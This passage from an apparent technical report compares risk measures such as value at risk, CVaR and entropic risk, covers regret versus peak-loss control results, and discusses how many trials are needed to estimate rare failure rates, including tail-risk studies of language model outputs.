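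The measures also differ on heavy tails. The first section compared two distributions, one of them heavy-tailed, that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss above 100. At the worst 0.1%, the VaR is 100 for both, while the CVaR is 200 for the heavy-tailed one and 114 for the other. The entropic risk of the heavy-tailed one is infinite for every positive γ, as it is for any heavy-tailed loss, because e^(γL) grows faster than the probabilities shrink. An infinite value is a useful warning, but it can't be used to choose between two heavy-tailed policies.

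### Coherent risk measures

In 1999, Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed four axioms for risk measures. They called a measure that satisfies all four coherent. For a measure ρ and losses X and Y, the axioms are:

- **Monotonicity:** if X is never greater than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- **Translation invariance:** adding a certain loss c adds exactly c to the risk, so ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c.
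- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying every loss by a positive number k multiplies the risk by k.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of a total is at most the sum of the separate risks, so ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

The mean, CVaR and the maximum satisfy all four coherence axioms. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) states that banking regulations treat coherent measures such as CVaR as a gold standard.

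VaR violates subadditivity, because the VaR of a total loss can exceed the sum of the individual VaRs. At the worst 1%, the VaR of B's total loss over 100 independent uses is 0, because the chance of any failure is just under 1%. Over 101 uses, the chance is just over 1% and the VaR jumps to 1,000. An evaluator who approved each use separately because its VaR was 0 would have no warning of this jump. The CVaR over 101 uses is about 1,005, which is below the sum of the individual CVaRs, 101 × 10 = 1,010, as subadditivity requires.

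The entropic measure satisfies the first two axioms but violates the other two. Suppose a company deploys two copies of B. If they fail independently, their combined entropic risk is 233, exactly twice the risk of one copy. If a shared flaw makes them always fail together, it is 1,079, which violates subadditivity. Many people would agree, though, that losing 2,000 at once is more than twice as bad as losing 1,000. The CVaR at the worst 1% is 20 in both cases. The entropic measure's behavior may be more useful to a developer who runs thousands of copies of one model.

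Coherence is therefore weak evidence that a measure is suitable for catastrophes. It rules out some inconsistencies, but the mean satisfies every axiom and still ranks B first.

### CVaR as a limited worst case

CVaR can also be written as a worst case over probability distributions:

CVaR_α(L) = the largest value of E[w × L], for weights w between 0 and 1/α with E[w] = 1

An imaginary adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by its weight w, choosing the weights to maximize the expected loss. The weights must average 1 so that the new probabilities add up to 100%. At a tail level of 1%, no outcome can become more than 100 times as likely. The adversary can raise B's chance of failure from 0.01% to 1%, for an expected loss of 10, and C's chance of losing 20 from 2% to 100%, for an expected loss of 20.

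*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes 1/α, where α is the tail level, as the adversary's budget. When α is 100%, the budget is 1, so the adversary can change nothing and CVaR equals the mean. As α approaches zero, the budget grows without limit and CVaR approaches the maximum.

This means CVaR can also protect against distribution shift. If no outcome is more than 100 times as likely in deployment as in testing, B's average loss in deployment is at most 10. For the robot at the ledge, a fall has a loss of 1,000 and a 1% chance in the simulator. The CVaR over the worst third of outcomes is 30, which is also the highest average loss if the chance of falling can rise to 3%. The detour, with a loss of 20, has the lower CVaR at any tail level below 50%.

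The entropic measure also equals a worst case, but it penalizes the adversary for changing the probabilities instead of setting a fixed limit on the changes. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions, divided by γ. For B with γ = 0.01, the adversary does best by raising the chance of failure from 0.01% to about 69%. The expected loss is then 687.8, and subtracting the penalty of 571.4 leaves 116.4.

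Entropic value at risk is a variant that caps the divergence at ln(1/α) instead of penalizing it. For the worst 1%, the measure is about 574 for B, 20 for C and 1 for A. It is coherent and dilutes B's failure far less than CVaR does at the same tail level. Like the entropic measure, it is infinite for heavy-tailed losses.

### From single outcomes to whole runs

A system that acts over many steps needs a measure of its total loss, and CVaR can rank systems differently depending on whether one outcome means a single use or the total over many uses. Per use, A has the lowest CVaR at the worst 1%. For the total over 10,000 independent uses, the CVaR is about 4,400 for B, 4,800 for C and 10,000 for A, which makes A the worst. Ranking A worst makes sense if losses are sums of money that add up, but it would mislead if a single loss of 1,000 were irreparable.

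Minimizing a tail measure of the total loss requires more than an estimate of the expected future loss. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates that expectation for each state and action, while distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution. At the foot of the ledge, an ordinary system would learn that the expected loss is 10, and a distributional one would learn that the loss is 0 with probability 99% and 1,000 with probability 1%.

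The system calculates the distributions backward, from later states to earlier ones. To get the distribution for a state and an action, it mixes the distributions of the possible next states according to their probabilities and adds the loss of the current step. If walking to the ledge has a loss of 5, the total loss from the start of the walk is 5 with 99% probability and 1,005 with 1% probability. The system can then calculate the mean, VaR or CVaR of each option from its distribution.

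Choosing the action with the lowest CVaR at each step can fail, as an example from Hau and colleagues shows. The losses below are their rewards subtracted from 100. Half of all runs have a fixed loss of 90. In the other half, the system must choose between two actions. The safe action always gives a loss of 100, and the risky one gives 150 with probability 40% and 0 with probability 60%.

Suppose the designer wants to minimize CVaR over the worst 70% of all runs. Judged only from the junction, the risky action has a CVaR of 86 and the safe action 100, so the system takes the risk. Over all runs, the risky action has a CVaR of 107 and the safe action 97. The worst 70% of all runs includes every loss of 150 and 90 and none of the risky action's zeros. From the junction alone, the worst 70% includes some of those zeros, which lowers the risky action's CVaR.

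The entropic measure avoids this problem. Because e^(γ(past + future)) = e^(γ × past) × e^(γ × future), losses already incurred multiply every option's score by the same factor. The other branches of the run add the same amount to every score, so neither changes which option is best. Liang and Luo prove that a system can therefore find the best policy by working backward one step at a time, but their bounds on the regret of learning it grow exponentially with γ times the number of steps.

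### A step-by-step method for CVaR

Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed a way to do the same for CVaR in 2015. Their program keeps a running tail level alongside the state:

1. The running level starts at the tail level the designer wants, say 50%.
2. At each step, the imaginary adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor of at most 1 divided by the running level. The new probabilities must add up to 100%.
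3. In the next state, the running level is the old level times that state's factor.
4. Working backward from the last step, the program finds the best action for every combination of state and running level.

Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler had developed a decomposition of this kind, which is exact for a fixed policy. Chow and colleagues extended it to choose the best action at each step. The method was attractive because the running level always lies between 0 and 1, so a program can cover the range with a fine grid. It also seemed to give the best policy for every starting level at once. Several later algorithms relied on it, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles.

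Hau and colleagues proved in 2023 that the method can fail no matter how fine the grid is. In the junction example with a starting level of 50%, the true CVaR is 100 for the safe action and 114 for the risky one. The program calculates 96, which no policy can achieve.

The error comes from letting the system respond to the adversary. If the system always takes the safe action, the adversary's best move is to double the probability of the junction, from 50% to 100%, which gives an expected loss of 100. But doubling the probability also raises the running level at the junction to 100%, where CVaR equals the mean. The program then has the system take the risky action, whose mean loss is 60. The adversary therefore does better by raising the junction's probability to 60%. Both actions then have a CVaR of 100 at the junction, and the total is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96.

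The adversary is only a device for calculating the average of the worst runs, so the system cannot react to its choice. Calculating a policy's true CVaR requires fixing the policy first and then finding the worst reweighting. The program instead lets the action depend on the reweighting, which reverses the order of a minimum and a maximum.

The mistake can also produce a bad policy. In another of their examples, with three actions and outcomes measured as rewards, the program predicts a CVaR of 100 at the worst 50% and selects one of two actions whose true CVaR is 0. The third action has a CVaR of 50, but the program does not select it at any tail level. They show that the gap can be arbitrarily large and can arise at any tail level strictly between 0 and 100%. They suspect that earlier researchers missed the problem because the method works for evaluating a fixed policy.

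### No single policy for every level

Godbout and Durand investigate whether a better algorithm could fix the method. They first prove that, for a policy whose actions depend on the running level, the method can underestimate the tail loss but never overestimate it, so it can make a policy look safer than it is.

They also identify when the calculation is exact. Some assignment of running levels to every part of every possible run must produce the truly worst reweighting, obey the limits at each step and lead the policy to take the actions it actually takes. In the junction example, the worst reweighting for the safe action requires a running level of 100% at the junction. If the policy takes the safe action only at lower levels, no assignment meets all three conditions.

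Their main result concerns the hope of a single policy for all starting levels. They return to the example with three actions and calculate the best action for three starting levels:

| Starting tail level | Adversary's factor for the junction | Running level at the junction | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 50% | Second |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | Third |
| 75% | 2/3 | 50% | First |

A policy that observes only the state and the running level cannot tell these three cases apart, so it must take the same action in all of them and is wrong for at least two of the three starting levels. No algorithm can avoid this, because the policy lacks the information it needs. The proof covers deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation.

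This rules out training a single policy of this kind and letting the user set its degree of caution at the start. Godbout and Durand recommend training a policy for each target level instead. They still see practical value in the running level because it is bounded, and they leave open whether the method can be made exact for a single target.

### What still works

One sound approach keeps track of the loss so far instead of a running tail level. It relies on another formula for CVaR:

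CVaR_α(L) = the smallest value, over all thresholds θ, of θ + E[max(L − θ, 0)] / α

For a fixed threshold θ, the program finds the policy with the smallest expected excess above θ. It then repeats this for other thresholds and keeps the best result. In the junction example at the worst 50%, a threshold of 90 gives the correct values, 90 + 5 / 0.5 = 100 for the safe action and 90 + 12 / 0.5 = 114 for the risky one. Choosing the policy and choosing the threshold are both minimizations, so their order doesn't matter and the earlier error cannot occur.

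The system must track its accumulated loss because the effect of a new loss depends on the total so far. With a threshold of 100, a loss of 20 adds nothing to the excess if the total is 50, but adds 20 if the total is 100. The total can take a continuous range of values with no natural upper limit, so researchers have often considered this approach inefficient. It also finds the best policy for only one target level at a time.

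Unlike CVaR, VaR allows an exact method with a running tail level. Hau and colleagues prove this by expressing VaR without an adversary that chooses tail levels to work against the system. The result is of limited use for preventing catastrophes, because a policy with the best possible VaR may have enormous losses just beyond the cut-off. They also show that a published step-by-step method for entropic value at risk is wrong even for evaluating a fixed policy. They give a correct formula for evaluation, but choosing actions with it can still produce a suboptimal policy.

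A designer could also apply CVaR at every step to the CVaR already calculated for the next step. A program can solve this by working backward from the last step, but the adversary's power to change probabilities multiplies across steps. With a tail level of 10%, the adversary can make an outcome up to ten times as likely at each step, so over six steps it can make some runs up to a million times as likely. The result no longer describes the worst 10% of runs, and it may be far more cautious than the designer intended.

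### Limiting the tail of a language model's output

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that limits the risk from a language model's worst responses without retraining the model, whereas the methods described so far choose a policy step by step. It filters responses using an automatic score, such as one for toxicity, and uses human ratings to decide how strict the filter must be.

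The calibration has four steps:

1. The model generates several responses to each of a sample of prompts. Every response gets an automatic score and a human rating.
2. For each possible cut-off, the method keeps the responses with automatic scores below it. It records the worst human rating among them for each prompt, or 0 if none remain.
3. It estimates the CVaR of these ratings over all prompts and adds a margin for sampling error.
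4. It selects the most permissive cut-off for which the result, and the results for all stricter cut-offs, stay below a target.

In deployment, the model generates responses until one scores below the cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the automatic scorer disagrees with people, because the method calibrates the filter on human ratings. But a poor scorer rejects many harmless responses, so the model has to generate more before one passes.

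Chen and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model Meta released in 2023. They drew 10,000 prompts from a collection designed to provoke toxic text and generated 40 responses to each. After removing low-quality and near-duplicate responses, they kept at most 32 per prompt. They used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing. The tail levels were the worst 50%, 25% and 10%, with targets from 0.15 to 0.35 and a confidence of 95%.

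This experiment used a standard toxicity classifier in place of human raters, and versions of that classifier retrained on biased data as the automatic scorer. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78, depending on the retrained version.

The average CVaR on the test prompts stayed below the target in every setting. The main method came closer to the target than two more conservative alternatives and needed fewer responses per prompt. Its advantage grew as the tail level became smaller. Higher correlation between the scorers reduced the number of responses the model had to generate.

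The main guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the number of calibration prompts grows. The two alternatives have finite-sample guarantees, but one of them, when calibrated on 6,000 prompts, assigns the worst possible score to roughly the top 1.8%, so it could not certify anything useful about the worst 1%. All three guarantees also require new prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, and prompts written to provoke toxic output would not.

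The tail levels suit frequent, moderate harm. If toxicity runs from 0 to 1, a model with a CVaR of 0.35 at the worst 10% could still score 1 on 3.5% of all prompts. A failure that occurs on 1 prompt in 10,000 adds at most 0.001 to the CVaR at that level, so a model could meet the strictest target and still fail as often as policy B.

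## Where the measures conflict and what each costs

The five measures in the previous section ranked three simple policies in five different orders, even though every loss and probability was known. The conflicts are worse for a system that has to learn while it acts. A controller can have very low regret but no limit on its largest error. Measures that are more sensitive to rare disasters can also require far more data.

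### Regret against peak loss

Some systems have a physical limit that they must never cross, such as the angle at which a balancing robot falls over. A natural measure for them is the worst-case peak, the largest deviation that can ever occur. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, calculates the best achievable peak for a small control problem. A single number x_t describes how far the system is from where it should be, and it changes at each step according to

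x_(t+1) = a × x_t + u_t + w_t

Here u_t is the controller's correction and w_t is a disturbance between −1 and 1. Without correction, a deviation is multiplied by the constant a at every step, so it grows fivefold if a = 5 and also changes sign each time if a = −5. The system starts at 0. The controller knows only that a lies between −Δ and Δ, and an adversary chooses a and the disturbances. When Δ is 1 or more, no fixed rule of the form "correct by k times the deviation" stabilizes the system for every possible a, so the controller has to learn about a as it goes.

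Ho proves that the smallest worst-case peak any controller can guarantee is exactly 1 + Δ. For Δ = 5, the adversary can force a peak of at least 6 in two steps:

1. The first disturbance moves the system from 0 to 1. This reveals nothing about a, because a was multiplied by zero.
2. The controller must choose a correction without knowing whether a is 5 or −5. Whatever it chooses, at least one of these values moves the system to 5 or beyond, and the next disturbance adds 1.

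The optimal controller tracks the interval of values of a that fit all its observations, and applies the correction that would return the system to 0 if a were the midpoint. The step after a deviation of size x narrows this interval to a width of at most 2/x, so large deviations are informative. In the attack above, the controller makes no correction at step 2, and only a = 5 with a full disturbance can then produce a deviation of 6. This determines a exactly, and the controller keeps the deviation within 1 from then on.

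This controller never experiments, and Ho shows that experiments raise the peak. With Δ = 5, a test input of size 1 at the start raises the worst-case peak from 6 to 11. A controller that studies the system for a while and then fixes its rule permanently also has a worst-case peak of at least 11. If its test inputs are never larger than the largest disturbance, its peak is infinite, because the adversary can cancel every test. Extra exploration made large failures rarer in the bandit problems discussed earlier, where one exploratory play caused only a limited loss. Here, the system can multiply a test input by Δ before the controller learns anything from it.

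Ho then compares the peak with regret relative to a controller that knows a, and proves that neither guarantee implies the other.

Ho gets low regret with an unbounded peak by adding test inputs to the optimal controller at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Each input is larger than the last, with no upper limit, so the deviations also grow without limit. The loss is 1 for every step at which the deviation exceeds a threshold slightly above 1, and 0 otherwise. A controller given the value of *a* never crosses the threshold. Each test input causes a huge deviation, but that deviation reveals *a* almost exactly, so the system is back below the threshold after at most three bad steps. A million steps include 19 test inputs, so the regret is at most 57 plus a constant that does not depend on the number of steps, T. The regret grows like ln T, or like ln ln T if the tests are at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536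 and so on.

For the opposite case, Ho uses the peak-optimal controller and sets the loss equal to the size of the deviation. Suppose Δ = 5 and a = 1, and a single disturbance moves the system to 1/6. The controller's interval for a still runs from −5 to 5, so its midpoint is 0 and the controller does nothing. Since a = 1, the deviation stays at 1/6. This observation fits every a from −5 to 7, so the interval does not shrink and the same thing happens at every later step. A controller given the value of a would remove the deviation immediately. The regret is therefore (T − 1)/6, or about 167,000 over a million steps, although the deviation never gets close to 6.

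The two constructions use different losses, but Ho says the conflict remains because both results also hold when the loss is the size of the deviation. If the gaps between test inputs double each time and the inputs' sizes grow like √t, regret grows like √T and the peak is still unbounded. The logarithmic rates hold only for the count of bad steps. In simulations with Δ = 5 and 80 attack strategies, the experimenting controller's regret never exceeded about 34√T, or about 34,000 over a million steps.

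| Measure | Peak-optimal controller | Controller with growing test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case peak | 1 + Δ | Unbounded |
| Regret, counting bad steps | Bounded | Grows like ln T |
| Regret, adding up deviations | Grows like T | Grows like √T |

Changing the loss reverses which controller has the lower regret, while peak deviation ranks them the same way whichever loss is used. Ho concludes that regret cannot certify safety. This is convincing for losses that treat every deviation as recoverable, as losses in this field usually do. If a deviation above 100 destroyed the system and caused a loss at every later step, the controller with growing test inputs would have linear regret, as in the earlier examples with traps.

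The other half of the result, the linear regret, also applies only to one particular peak-optimal controller. Ho proves that every peak-optimal controller must use the midpoint when the remaining uncertainty could do the most damage, but has some freedom at other times. A deviation stuck at 1/6 is far from that situation, so the theorem does not rule out a controller with the same peak and much lower regret.

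The exact result also covers only scalar systems, whose state is a single number. Ho conjectures that the best peak grows roughly like Δ^n when the state has n numbers, but the exact value is unknown. The result assumes that the controller measures the state perfectly and can make corrections of any size without penalty, and that a stays constant. If a could change at every step, no controller could guarantee a finite peak once Δ reached 1.

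### Worst-case loss against regret

Critics of worst-case planning say it is too cautious. Kurtz and van Parys examine this criticism with a purchasing problem in which a buyer chooses quantities of 50 goods, with known weights and uncertain prices, to reach a required total weight as cheaply as possible. They generated 5,000 sets of prices from a normal distribution, used 80% of them for planning and tested the plans on the rest. A worst-case plan guards against all prices within a chosen distance of the average.

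The distances that gave a good balance between average and worst-case cost in the tests were so small that the uncertainty set did not contain any of the test cases, or even any of the cases used for planning. The formal guarantee therefore did not apply to any of them. Beyond a certain size, larger sets raised both the average cost and the cost in the worst test case.

The delivery-hub example showed that minimax regret can protect less than a naive plan that simply trusts the prediction. In the purchasing problem, regret-based planning gave the naive plan when the uncertainty set was small. With larger sets, its costs were very high by every measure in the test. (This was an approximate version that considered only the price sets in the planning data, because the exact problem is too hard to solve.)

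The compromise that Kurtz and van Parys propose, globalized adversarial regret optimization, uses the adversarial regret described earlier, the gap between a plan's worst-case loss and the best achievable one. With r as the largest error in the uncertainty set, the method looks for the plan with the smallest α for which

adversarial regret at r ≤ α × φ(r), for every error size r

The designer chooses the function φ, which determines how quickly the gap may grow with the error. If φ is always 1, α limits the gap in units of loss. If φ(r) is the best achievable worst-case loss at r, α limits the gap as a percentage of it. Suppose three plans have the following worst-case losses:

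| Plan | No error | Errors up to moderate | Errors up to large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10 | 60 | 220 |
| Middle | 30 | 50 | 140 |
| Cautious | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Best achievable | 10 | 50 | 100 |

The largest gap is 120 for the naive plan, 40 for the middle plan and 80 for the cautious plan, so the method selects the middle plan when φ is 1. The second version uses percentages. Its largest gaps are 120%, 200% and 800% respectively, so it selects the naive plan. If any loss above 200 is a catastrophe, the naive plan is the only one of the three that can cause one.

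The choice of φ is a design judgment, and there is no guarantee that α will be small. If α is large, no single plan stays close to the best achievable result at every error size. For catastrophes, even the best achievable result may be unacceptable.

In the tests with normally distributed prices, most versions of the compromise balanced average and worst-case cost better than the other methods. With heavy-tailed prices, the ranking depended on the measure. Versions in which φ grew at least in proportion to 1 + r had among the lowest average costs, but higher worst-case costs than most of the other methods. The version with φ = 1 came close to the lowest worst-case cost. Ordinary worst-case planning also did well on that measure, but its 90th-percentile cost was higher than the naive plan's.

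A result in Nietert and Kuhn's *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (October 2026) supports using regret. They study linear formulas that predict several outputs from several inputs. The formula is fitted to one distribution and then used on another within a limited Wasserstein distance of the first. Regret is the formula's average squared error on the new distribution minus that of the best linear formula for that distribution.

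Minimizing the largest regret achieves the best possible rate here. When there are at least as many inputs as outputs, minimizing worst-case loss can make regret too large by a factor of about the square root of the number of outputs, which is 10 for 100 outputs, ignoring constants. Ordinary fitting without protection can have unlimited regret.

The cause is noise in the outputs that no formula can predict. On any given distribution, this noise adds the same amount to every formula's error, so it cancels out of the regret. It remains in the worst-case loss, though, and can change which formula minimizes that loss. In Nietert and Kuhn's constructions, the resulting formula is far too sensitive to one input. The problem disappears if there are only a few outputs or if the noise is concentrated in a few directions. A simpler method that penalizes large coefficients also achieves the best rate,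 so a designer can get that rate without solving the minimax regret problem.

Each paper uses a measure that favors its own conclusion. Nietert and Kuhn judge every method by regret, while Kurtz and van Parys criticize minimax regret mainly for its worst-case loss. Worst-case planning minimizes worst-case loss over its uncertainty set, so no other method can beat it on that measure. The right measure depends on the decision. As with the delivery hub, regret suits a choice between formulas when someone will use one of them anyway, but not the choice of whether to deploy a system at all.

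### Tail sensitivity against data

A smaller tail level makes conditional value at risk (CVaR) more sensitive to rare failures, but the system then takes longer to learn which policy is best. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, calculate how much longer. Their simplest case is a bandit with A arms, K episodes and rewards between 0 and 1. Regret adds up, over all episodes, the CVaR of the chosen arm's loss minus the lowest CVaR of any arm. They prove that for any algorithm and any tail level α below 50%, there is a problem in which expected regret is at least about

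√((A − 1) × K / α) / 65

once K is large enough. Moving from the worst 10% to the worst 0.1% divides α by 100 and so multiplies this bound by 10. With 10 arms and a million episodes, it rises from about 145 to about 1,450. The average regret per episode is proportional to 1/√(α × K), so the system needs 100 times as many episodes to get back to the same average. Going on to the worst 0.01%, the level at which CVaR no longer dilutes policy B's failure, takes another tenfold increase in episodes.

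The proof uses two arms whose failure rates are almost equal. In a simple version, a failure has a loss of 1, one arm fails with probability α, and the other fails half as often. The worst fraction α of outcomes is all failures for the first arm and half failures for the second, so their CVaRs are 1 and 0.5. At a tail level of 10%, the system has to distinguish failure rates of 10% and 5%, which takes on the order of 40 trials. At 0.1%, it has to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%, which takes about 4,000. The worse arm fails about four times on average in either case, so the system needs roughly the same number of failures to learn from, but about 100 times as many trials to observe them. This is acceptable in a simulator, but not when even one failure would be irreparable.

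For bandits, Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that matches the lower bound apart from constant and logarithmic factors. For systems that act over several steps, they match it only by assuming that total rewards are continuously distributed. Without that assumption, their regret bound grows like 1/α, so the same move from 10% to 0.1% makes it 100 times larger, and the system would need 10,000 times as many episodes to compensate. The assumption excludes policies like B, whose loss is either 0 or 1,000, so the better guarantee does not cover the sudden, rare failures that would lead someone to choose a small tail level.

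The entropic risk measure can be much more expensive. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, consider episodes of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let γ be the risk parameter and T the total number of steps in all episodes. They prove that, for large enough H and enough episodes, every algorithm has an expected regret in some problem of at least the order of

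(e^(γH/2) − 1) / γ × √(T × ln T)

As γ approaches zero, the first factor approaches H/2, the value for a system that only considers the mean. The table compares the two.

| γ | Steps per episode | First factor | Multiple of the value for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 65 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,474 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 220,255 | 2,203 |

The growth comes from the exponential weights, which give the worst possible episode e^(γH) times the weight of the best one. With γ = 0.1 and H = 100 steps, that factor is about 22,000, so a disastrous episode with a probability of 1 in 22,000 can affect the result as much as all the harmless ones together. Observing one such episode would typically require running the system for tens of thousands of episodes.

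Fei and colleagues show that the measure stays between 0 and H for every γ, so this is not an effect of the units. Regret therefore cannot exceed H per episode. Even a system that learns nothing stays within this limit, though its total regret can grow linearly forever. Ignoring constants, the lower bound falls below the limit only after about 380,000 episodes in the second row of the table and about 7 billion in the third. Until then, even an algorithm that exactly matched the lower bound would have no useful guarantee.

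The designer can avoid this difficulty by choosing a small γ, but this also removes most of the protection. In the first row, learning is only 30% harder than for the mean, but the worst episode has only 2.7 times the weight of the best, so a disaster with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has almost no effect on the result. The same exponential increase in difficulty applies to systems that seek risk, because they give extreme weight to rare good outcomes.

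### Choosing a measure

For small, frequent losses that add up, such as delivery delays, the mean is usually the best measure. It needs the least data, and a policy with a lower mean will almost certainly do better over many uses. Regret is more useful for judging how well a system learns, because it separates poor decisions from difficult conditions. A robot that arrives late in a snowstorm has a high loss but no regret if no policy could have been faster. Both measures are poor guides when a single mistake is irreparable, unless the loss includes everything the mistake makes impossible later.

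Worst-case loss is best justified when an attacker chooses the conditions. Even if only one prompt in a billion defeats a model's safeguards, that rarity gives little protection when people are searching for the prompt and will share it. The peak is suited to a limit that a system must never cross, because later good behavior does not lower the peak. In either case, the designer needs an uncertainty set that covers what can happen and at least one policy with an acceptable worst case.

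Minimax regret suits a choice that has to be made anyway, when much of the loss is unavoidable and varies between scenarios, as in Nietert and Kuhn's regression problem. Adversarial regret is designed for predictions that are usually accurate but occasionally wrong by an unknown amount. With it, the designer doesn't have to guess the size of the error, provided that α turns out to be small and the best achievable worst case is tolerable.

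CVaR works well when losses have a common scale and failures are frequent enough to sample, as with toxic responses from a chatbot. It lets an organization limit the average of its worst outcomes, and it gives some protection if those outcomes become more common after deployment. Value at risk suits questions about capacity, such as how many human reviewers a company needs to clear its queue on 99% of days. The size of the backlog on the remaining days may not matter much, unless the queue contains reports of suicide threats. The entropic measure is easiest to justify when doubling the number of failures more than doubles the harm, for example when thousands of copies of one model share a flaw. Its drawbacks are manageable if runs are short and losses have a known maximum.

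For irreparable harm, a developer could first set a limit on the total probability of catastrophe over the deployment, or on the peak if there is a physical threshold. The developer would then choose the policy with the lowest mean loss or regret among those that respect the limit. This avoids having to decide how many late deliveries are worth one death. Ho's result gives some reason to think that the second step can lower mean loss or regret, because achieving the best possible peak determines the controller's action only in the most dangerous situations.

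Training usually requires a single objective, but a safety report can include several measures. Kurtz and van Parys note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires probability assessments at three levels, and that NASA encourages engineers to report a curve showing the probability of exceeding each level of loss. For policy B, this curve would be 0.01% for every loss from 0 up to 1,000 and zero from 1,000 on. A regulator could use it to calculate the mean, value at risk, CVaR and entropic risk at settings of its own choosing instead of the developer's. Regret would also require a curve for the comparison policy, and the worst case would require one for every condition in the uncertainty set.

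## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to observe

Every measure of policy B depends on its failure rate, which the examples so far have assumed to be 1 in 10,000. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate this rate. The obvious way is to run the system many times and count the failures.

### How far counting goes

If a system's failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. It is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

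Policy B, as the first section showed, will probably get through 1,000 trials without a failure. Its observed mean loss and tail measures would then all be 0, so B would look better than A and C on every measure. The upper bound on its failure rate, 0.3%, gives a more accurate picture. If the evaluator knows that a failure would cause a loss of 1,000, that rate implies a mean loss of 3 and a CVaR of 300 over the worst 1% of outcomes. To show that B's mean loss is below C's 0.4, the evaluator needs about 7,500 trials without a failure, and B has only a 47% chance of completing that many.

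This kind of test is hard to pass. A system whose true failure rate equals the limit passes only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system needs a true failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit.

Estimating a rate takes more trials than bounding it. If the trials produce k failures, the standard error is about 1/√k of the estimate, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. For a failure rate of one in a million, that means about 100 million trials.

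Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this reasoning to software that flies aircraft. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion, one test computer would have to run for over a million years to produce one expected failure at that rate, and 10,000 computers would need more than a century.

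They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the designer multiplies the versions' failure rates. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 runs would fail together once in 10 billion runs only if their failures were independent. In experiments, however, separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Confirming independence at such low rates would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save.

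Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian inference. If an evaluator initially considers all failure rates equally likely, then after n trials without failure, the chance that the next m trials also have no failures is about n/(n + m). A system that has completed 10,000 trials without failure therefore has about a 50% chance of completing another 10,000 without failure, and about a 1% chance of completing another million. Anyone who is much more confident than this is relying on something other than the tests, such as knowledge of how the engineers built the system.

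Counting failures partly works for driverless cars, because large fleets drive many miles and society tolerates some rate of crashes. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Estimating the fleet's own rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Even if nobody had died over that distance, the 95% upper bound on its death rate would be 2.4 per 100 million miles, about twice the rate for human drivers.

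Injuries are far more common than deaths, so estimating their rate takes fewer miles of driving. Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had injury crashes at a significantly lower rate than human drivers, according to a 2025 paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at the company. But every software update changes the system, so miles driven before an update are evidence about the new version only if the evaluator assumes that the update made nothing worse.

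### One query, many answers

A language model usually generates text partly at random, so it can refuse a request many times and then comply. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that it makes the model produce the behavior in question. The model's failure rate in use is the average elicitation probability over all the queries people send.

A few queries can dominate this average. If one query in a million has an elicitation probability of 20% and each of the others has a probability of one in a billion, the expected number of failures in a million queries is about 0.201, and the one bad query contributes 0.2 of that.

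Safety tests often ask each question only once or a few times, which reveals little about low elicitation probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without trying to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they first generated one answer by always choosing the most probable next word, then sampled 10,000 answers at random. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

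| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers per request can also change which model looks safer. With few answers, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed at around 1,000 answers.

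With this many answers, even a small error rate in the judge matters. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The result for Olmo-3-7B eases this concern somewhat, because if false alarms were equally likely for every request, their rate on that model's answers could be at most about 1 in 50,000. The judge might still make more mistakes with the other models.

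### Importance sampling

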